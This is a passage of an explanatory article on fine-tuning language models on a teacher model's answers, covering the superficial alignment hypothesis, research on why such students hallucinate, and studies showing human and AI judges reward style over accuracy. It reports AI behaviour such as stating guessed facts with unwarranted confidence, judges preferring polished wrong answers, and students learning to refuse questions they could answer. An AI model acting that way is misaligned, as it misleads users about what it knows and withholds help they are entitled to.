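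The low percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. In a 300-token answer, 5% is 15 tokens, as many as the facts took up in the invented dataset, and changing just one could make a right answer wrong. The base model's predictions also draw on everything the fine-tuned model has already written, including any facts. The kinds of words that shifted are stronger evidence than the percentage, because a model that had learned many new facts would presumably show shifts at names and dates too.

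Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the style without changing any parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a good assistant and three example answers before the user's question. The examples restate the question, list detailed points and end with a summary. GPT-4 rated most aspects of the answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for the fine-tuned version released by its developer. The weaker Llama-2 7B scored 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below the 4.46 of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

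Llama-2's score for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 with plainly written examples to 4.16 with URIAL. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so it had not learned any new facts. Either URIAL's format helped the model produce facts it had already learned, or GPT-4 scored the answers higher because of their presentation. The researchers acknowledge that coding and mathematics may still require fine-tuning.

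Style can also affect how much a model tells the user. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that banning commas from the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut their average length from 685 tokens to 297 and the number of distinct content words by 41%. The model evidently relied on a familiar template to express its knowledge, and lost much of the content without it.

### Light and full fine-tuning

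How much a student learns from its training answers also depends on how many parameters the developer trains. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, freezes the original parameters and trains additional ones, usually less than 1% of the total. Full fine-tuning can change all the original parameters. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, using the token-shift method.

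Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B with LoRA mainly changed the first 5% of each sentence and style words such as "typically". Training on 52 or 326 times as much data made no significant difference to GPT-4's ratings. Full fine-tuning on the Alpaca answers from text-davinci-003 shifted tokens of every kind. Of the words that began with a shifted token, 81% also appeared in the training data, but this means little on its own because the 52,000 training answers contain most common words.

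In models trained on human-written answers, human experts traced 87% of a sample of hallucinated phrases to training examples about similar concepts after full fine-tuning, compared with 14% after LoRA. In another case, a fully fine-tuned model answered a question about the longest and shortest English words with material from training examples about a basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Full fine-tuning had therefore stored some content from individual examples, but the model used it to answer the wrong questions.

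Copying a long format also caused errors. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers, the student trained on the shortened answers hallucinated less, though its own answers had less depth. The researchers limit their conclusions to general-purpose instruction data and note that training for a specific skill may work differently.

### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested that possibility in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on either 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 examples from the relevant benchmark's training set. GPT-4o then chose between the answers.

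| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA data | GPT-4o prefers task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer problems right. LIMA's evaluation relied on preferences, so it could have missed a similar gap in accuracy.

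Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of task examples. Most formatting errors disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. Accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. This relationship can hold only over a limited range because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

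Their last experiment added facts from 100 news events that happened after the base model's cutoff. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events raised accuracy from 12% to 37% on follow-up questions that required combining an event with another fact. For a model first trained on multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. Training the base model on the events as plain text brought accuracy to only 16%, which agrees with the Gemini results on format.

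Newer work also finds that alignment changes more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that adding only the superficial part of alignment to a base model was enough for safety, but left it behind the aligned model on grade-school maths and TruthfulQA. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

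### The version that survives

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a version that can accommodate these results. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ is the task and $\delta$ is the target score. $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any training data or extra parameters it needs. In these terms, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many difficult tasks achievable with a short program.

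Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly. Reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and further training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. On this account, pretraining makes a skill accessible and later training greatly shortens the program needed to use it, so continued improvement with more data, as in the maths experiments, no longer contradicts the hypothesis. The tests covered maths, translation and instruction following, but not the recall of new facts.

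*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for facts. After training on 36,897 questions that it had answered correctly only some of the time, Qwen2-7B answered 19,059 of them reliably. Among questions left out of training, about 31% of those it had rarely answered correctly reached at least the "sometimes" level, compared with 3% of those it had never answered correctly. Some of this improvement was due to chance, but training seems to have helped mainly with knowledge the model already had.

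Fine-tuning can teach more than style. Focused training can improve skills, and it can add facts if the examples present them in a usable form. But pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, and a small, general set of a teacher's answers changes how the student writes long before it adds much to that knowledge. Those answers also give specific names and dates thousands of times, so the student can pick up the habit of giving them without learning the underlying facts.

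## Why a better-informed teacher can make a student guess

A student that copies its teacher's habit of giving specific names and dates will often be guessing, because the teacher knows facts that the student never learned. The imitation loss rewards "I don't know" only where the teacher wrote it. This argument predates ChatGPT. Later experiments support it for questions the student could never answer, but suggest a different cause for errors on facts the student used to get right.

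### The argument from missing knowledge

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considered models trained to reproduce what human experts do. This kind of training is known as behaviour cloning, and imitating a teacher model is a case of it. The expert often has information that the model lacks. People who know something don't ask about it or hedge, so a model that copies them asks and hedges just as rarely, with less to go on. Gao describes what happens then with a standard identity from probability theory:

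$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is what the expert writes, $h$ is the information that only the expert has, and $P(h)$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible value of $h$. Sampling $x$ directly is equivalent to drawing an $h$ at random from $P(h)$ and then writing what an expert would write after observing it.

Suppose a user asks where a minor poet was born. The teacher has learned the answer and writes "She was born in Leeds." The student has learned only roughly where British poets tend to come from. If it imitates the teacher well, it picks a likely city and writes "She was born in London" just as confidently.

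Gao worries most that nothing in the output shows when the model has filled a gap with a guess. He also describes the opposite case, where a model with more knowledge than the expert collects information it doesn't need and then ignores it. He considers this less dangerous, though it can make the model look less capable than it is. He expected both problems to persist in much stronger models because the training objective doesn't reward calibration.

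John Schulman of OpenAI applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output, using Alpaca's approach, would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often. (Alpaca's teacher was text-davinci-003.) He thought a developer could partly correct this by including training answers that express uncertainty, admit an error or challenge the question, although a student imitating them would not learn when such answers are appropriate.

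Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained Schulman's reasoning. If the model already knows the answer to a training question, fine-tuning strengthens a useful connection. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. The developer can't simply remove the harmful examples, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

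Goldberg argued that an open base model has probably learned different facts than OpenAI's model did, so training it on GPT outputs would teach it to invent answers. It might also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the GPT model had declined them. His remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is scored on each. Invented answers are mostly wrong, so a model that keeps inventing them scores badly in the long run.

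Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout the model, so the student might learn the new facts. The second was based on a chart in the InstructGPT paper, in which models fine-tuned on human-written answers hallucinated less than both their base models and models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The chart is compatible with the argument, since fine-tuning on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions could reduce hallucination overall even if the unfamiliar ones increase it. But neither Schulman nor Goldberg supported the argument with an experiment that separated the two kinds of question.

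### A student that knows 30 facts in 100

In a hypothetical test, a student model gets 100 factual questions. It knows the answers to 30, and each guess on the other 70 has a 5% chance of being right.

| The student's policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 33.5 | 66.5 | 0 | −33 |
| Abstain when it doesn't know | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

Guessing gains 3.5 right answers at the cost of 66.5 wrong ones. A test that counts only right answers still favours it. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises tests for giving "I don't know" the same penalty as an error. The speaker proposes one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a deduction for a wrong answer that depends on how confident the model ought to be before it answers. If the deduction is $\lambda$ and the chance of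 being right is $p$, the expected value of a guess is

$$p-(1-p)\lambda$$

which is positive only when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At $p=0.05$, guessing stops paying once a wrong answer costs more than about 0.053 points, so even a very small penalty would make this student better off abstaining.

The imitation loss contains no such penalty. Suppose that before training, the student admits ignorance on 40% of the unfamiliar questions and names something on the other 60%. When it does name something, it gives the right name a probability of 5%. Its loss on a right answer from the teacher then splits into two parts:

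$$-\log q(\text{name})=-\log q(\text{attempt})-\log q(\text{name}\mid\text{attempt})$$

On each question, the decision to attempt an answer contributes 0.51 to the student's loss, and the choice of name contributes 3.00. The student can remove the 0.51 from all 70 questions by learning one habit, attempting every question, but to remove the 3.00 it would have to learn 70 separate facts. After a little training, it may well have learned the habit but few of the facts, lowering its loss but giving more wrong answers.

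### Known and unknown facts

Testing the argument requires an estimate of what the student knew before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) estimated this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their training answers came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, rather than a teacher model. Wikidata therefore stands in for a teacher that always knows the answer.

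The researchers gave the base model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's answer when it always chose its most probable token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

| Grade | The base model's most probable answer | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
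| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right, and no sample is either | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 passes, by which point it could reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

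The model picked up unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, and a model trained without them scored about the same. After 50 passes they had done a lot of harm, in proportion to their share of the data. A simple equation fitted the results well ($R^2=0.86$):

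$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two quantities count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured drop was similar, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

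Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers not based on its own knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

They also trained models on one grade at a time.

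| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, best stopping point | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model got barely more than half of the highly known questions right, although it had answered all of them reliably before fine-tuning. Training worked best on facts the model could recall some of the time, rather than those it knew best. Training on such facts seems to help a model retrieve others like them.

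Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of the damage in the training set that was half unknown by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Over the whole test, that comes to about 36% right, 22% wrong and 41% unanswered, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model that always answered. Correct answers fell by about 7 points and errors by about 35, a less one-sided trade than in the invented example but still a good one for most uses. Further training did not lower the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

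The experiment was precise but narrow, because it studied one model with short answers. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* found an effect in the same direction with LLaMA 7B, which did consistently better after training on facts it knew than on unknown or mixed ones. Gekhman and colleagues also point to a result from FLAME that is closer to imitation. There, a model fine-tuned on text from a version of itself that could look things up became less factual than one trained on text written without that help.

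### Guesses that follow the training answers

Gekhman and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so in most of their experiments they couldn't distinguish a model that had lost a fact from one that had never had it and guessed. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at what a model does when it has no idea of the answer. They proposed that fine-tuning teaches it a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions:

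$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

$P$ is a distribution over answers that doesn't depend on the question, and $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$. For ordinary fine-tuning, the distribution that minimises this sum is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar training examples. A model that can't tell the questions in those examples apart can do no better than match that mix.

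They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One model trained on questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second model, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards a 25% probability for each letter, and the second moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D.

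The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, to compare three ways of labelling the training data.

- With the true answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples only, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

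An imitation model's data probably falls somewhere between the last two cases. A teacher such as ChatGPT admits ignorance when it lacks the answer. Some of those questions will be obscure enough to stump the student too, but the teacher will confidently answer many others that the student can't. The training data therefore contains too few admissions of ignorance, some of them on the wrong questions. This supports both Goldberg's warning about wrongly learned refusals and Schulman's point that imitation doesn't teach a model when to express doubt.

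The same pattern held for reinforcement learning, where how a model responds to unfamiliar questions depends on the scoring. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters lost 1.75 points on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for it. This qualifies Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, since it can produce guessing as well as prevent it.

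Kang and colleagues also tested training material from a better-informed model, though indirectly. Reinforcement learning on long answers often uses a separate model, called a reward model, to score each answer. They built two reward models from Llama 2 7B, training one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5 and the other on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. An automatic fact-checker had scored both sets. GPT-3.5's texts can contain true claims that Llama 2 cannot verify, so a reward model trained on them may learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

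| Share of true claims (all models based on Llama 2 7B) | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on existing reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The reward model trained on texts from GPT-3.5, a stronger model than the student, vastly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the one trained on texts from a model with the same knowledge gaps as the student did not. Both reward models gave better results than plain fine-tuning, but the second worked much better than the first.

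### New facts that damage old ones

A guessing habit doesn't obviously explain why PaLM 2-S lost facts it had always gotten right. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct cause in much smaller models, with about 44 million parameters, trained from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. No attribute could be worked out from the others, so the researchers could tell exactly what the model had learned.

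Fine-tuning such a model on new people made its accuracy on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of accuracy but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this drop.

Either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers could have caused the collapse. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a person's name to the place where the birthplace comes next. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and the researchers also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention layers. They concluded that the new facts were overwriting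 old ones in the feed-forward layers.

Kaplan, Gekhman (who also led the PaLM 2-S study) and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation against the guessing habit in larger models. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, again without a teacher model. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

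They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million name-like places, the model's accuracy on real places it had already learned fell by 39 points, while with random identifiers it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Neither a habit of answering without knowledge nor a shortage of storage space explains this difference. Either one should have made both sets harmful, since the model had learned nothing about either set beforehand and a million facts of either kind would need storing.

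The damage also grew as the invented places more closely resembled real cities. The researchers made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known places |
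|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject, its key $k$, to a direction $u$ for each possible answer. When the model learns that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a_j$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by approximately

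$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar keys, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. One such change is small, but thousands can add up until Greece overtakes Italy. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so the same lesson leaves Milan's score nearly unchanged.

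### Repairing the damage

If interference is the problem, a developer can try to keep the model's predictions from drifting while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together with a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

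$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The researchers call the copy a teacher, but it is an earlier version of the same model and contains no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as before. Limiting changes to the parameters instead of the probabilities was much less effective.

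If a developer doesn't need the model to learn the new facts, a simpler option is to train only the attention layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this kept accuracy on held-out known facts at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after standard fine-tuning. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts.

The researchers also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where the teacher was text-davinci-003. This was their only experiment with an imitation model. Llama 3.3 70B judged the quality of the answers.

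| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Answers the judge preferred | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard fine-tuning made the answers more appealing to the judge but slightly less accurate. The Berkeley group saw a larger effect of the same kind with ChatGPT as the teacher. Accuracy fell only 2.5 points from the base model, although the highest accuracy any run reached during training was 86.9%. Both methods avoided most of the decline, and self-distillation did so without making the answers less appealing.

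### What each account explains

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They have strong evidence that interference causes such errors. Gekhman and colleagues had found that models also got worse at types of question absent from training, and attributed this to a guessing habit. Interference could explain that result too, since names in those questions could resemble names in the training set.

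But their test contained only facts the model had known, so it couldn't show whether the model had also become more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg had that error in mind, and the experiments by Kang and colleagues are more relevant to it. When a question is truly unfamiliar, the model has no stored fact to damage, and changing the labels on unfamiliar training examples was enough to turn wrong answers into "I don't know". The random identifiers are also an imperfect test of the guessing habit, because a model might learn to answer confidently about strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for ordinary names.

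The same student can therefore develop both problems, probably at different speeds. Interference grows as the student learns new facts, which took PaLM 2-S many passes over the data. Developers of imitation models often stop after a few passes, which may avoid the worst of the interference. But a student can learn to answer every question without learning any new facts, and it could pick up that habit as early as it picks up the teacher's tone. If so, stopping early would protect the student's existing knowledge but wouldn't make it more likely to say when it doesn't know an answer.

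### Whether the student copies the teacher's confidence

A student copies confident wording quickly, but its token probabilities may still show doubt. In the minor poet example, the teacher always opens such answers with "She was born in", so the student learns to give those words a probability near 1. The student minimizes its loss on the next word, the city, by giving each city a probability that matches how often it is right for poets the student knows this little about. That might be 20% for London, 5% for Manchester and 4% for Leeds. Although the student's sentence expresses no doubt, the student is well calibrated at that token, because London would be right about a fifth of the time.

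In the multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model trained on evenly spread answers gave each letter about 25% on the least familiar questions, which is the right confidence for a blind guess. When it was trained on the B and C answers, its probabilities reflected the training data rather than its real chance of being right. A teacher whose answers favour certain names or places could bias a student in the same way.

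Some models are overconfident even in their probabilities. When Zucchet and colleagues asked their small models about people who had never appeared in training, the models confidently predicted wrong attributes instead of assigning probabilities based on how common each attribute was. This began when the models started to learn facts about people in the training data. They were still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so their probabilities partly reflected what they had learned. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly thought that larger models could estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they had learned the answer.

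Access to the teacher's probabilities might not solve the problem. If the teacher gives Leeds 95% because it has learned where the poet was born, the student is trained towards 95% even if it hasn't learned this. The student's confidence may then be right on the training questions and wrong on new ones, where it can copy the teacher's usual level of certainty without having the teacher's knowledge.

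None of these experiments measured calibration in a chatbot trained on another chatbot's answers, so they don't show how much doubt remains in the probabilities of a student trained on ChatGPT or GPT-4. A developer who has the student's parameters could check by comparing the probabilities it gives its answers with how often those answers are correct. A user sees only the text of an answer, such as "She was born in London," without its probability.

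## Why human and AI judges miss the errors

Several early imitation models earned their reputations in pairwise preference tests, in which a person or a judge model picks the better of two unlabelled answers or calls a tie. Developers turn the verdicts into a win rate or a chess-style rating for each model.

Judges make one overall choice between answers, but style is much easier to assess than accuracy. Length, layout and tone are visible at a glance, while checking a date or a claim about how an algorithm works takes a search or some expertise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer is wrong but looks better, and the other is right but plain. If 20% of raters check and choose the right answer, and 80% of the rest choose the better-looking one, the wrong answer gets 64% of the votes.

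In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people spot factual errors. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt and planted errors in one. Raters called 18% of the pairs ties. When they chose, they picked the answer without the planted errors 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that time limits and fatigue play a part, and that raters who miss the errors may judge by writing style instead.

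An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged more often when they were wrong (25% of answers) than when they were right (11%), but most of their wrong answers still had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, a rater who judged only by hedges would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time.

### Answers with planted errors

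*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compares how much judges penalize factual errors with how much they penalize short or badly written answers. Wu and Aji took 40 questions that need no special expertise from the set used to evaluate Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing severity, and two with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. It wrote each kind at about 100 words and again at about 50, and Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Pairing the 12 versions for each question in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons.

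The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, and two judge models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and yoga combined with flute-playing.

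The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two answer types have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first has an expected score of

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
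| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

A correct long answer had an expected score of only 0.59 against a long answer with several major errors when crowd workers judged, compared with 0.83 when experts judged and 0.97 when GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and answers with major errors above answers with poor grammar. In its written explanations, it sometimes pointed out the errors in a long answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

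Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar. That describes GPT-4 and Claude-1 fairly well, but the experts rated answers with major factual errors far below short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd workers' ratings are so close together that many of them may not have read the answers carefully, and they barely penalised poor grammar either.

When judges rated accuracy separately, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer (1158) well above the long one with several minor errors (993), reversing its overall preference. Crowd workers still gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether they were correct (963) or had several major errors (955). GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors but gave them too little weight in a single overall rating, while the crowd workers seem to have mostly missed them.

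### Judge scores and measured knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark that ranks real models by having a judge model compare their answers to 500 questions with GPT-4's. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, without telling it how to weigh them. Across the models tested, and averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

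These correlations can't show that style drove the verdicts. The same judge gave all the scores, so a good overall impression could have raised its style rating, and correctness also correlated highly with the verdicts.

Their second experiment is better evidence because they altered the answers. They changed one important fact in each of the top-scoring model's answers, for instance by replacing a condition that always held with one that never did. This lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. Even so, a benchmark that deducts so little for a serious error in every answer is a poor test of accuracy.

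Feuer and colleagues then compared judge scores with results on 19 existing benchmarks that have known answers. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B before and after preference optimisation, a second training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one.

| First-stage training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
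| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat (teacher: ChatGPT) | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge score rose in every case, and more than doubled in two, while world knowledge fell slightly, by 1 to 2 points. Safety improved by 5 points with Magpie and a little in the other cases. But a developer who looked only at the judge score would see large progress and no sign that the model now answered fewer factual questions correctly.

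The benchmark predicts which models people prefer. Across eight leading models, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers, was 0.40. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but the judge seems better at predicting votes than at measuring knowledge.

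### Correcting for length and formatting

If style wins votes, a developer can estimate how many and take them away. Chatbot Arena rates models with the Bradley–Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to it:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

- $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Without the sum, they would have to account for every vote, including those won by style.
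- $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $k$. LMSYS divides the difference by the two answers' total on that feature, so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one, and then normalises the result.
- $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote, and it is the same for all models. A positive value means that voters tend to prefer the answer with more of it.

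LMSYS fitted four features to users' votes and got coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or about 1.28. Formatting seems to matter little once the model accounts for length.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are one unit higher on all four features. The log-odds of A winning are $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. Style accounts for $0.249+0.031+0.024+0.019=0.323$ of that, which leaves 0.082 for the difference in strength. Since $\sigma(0.082)$ is about 0.52, A's expected share of the votes would be only 52% if both models wrote in the same style.

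On the real leaderboard, correcting for length and layout moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already pointed to GPT-4o mini's frequent use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude's tendency to refuse requests, which the correction doesn't directly cover.

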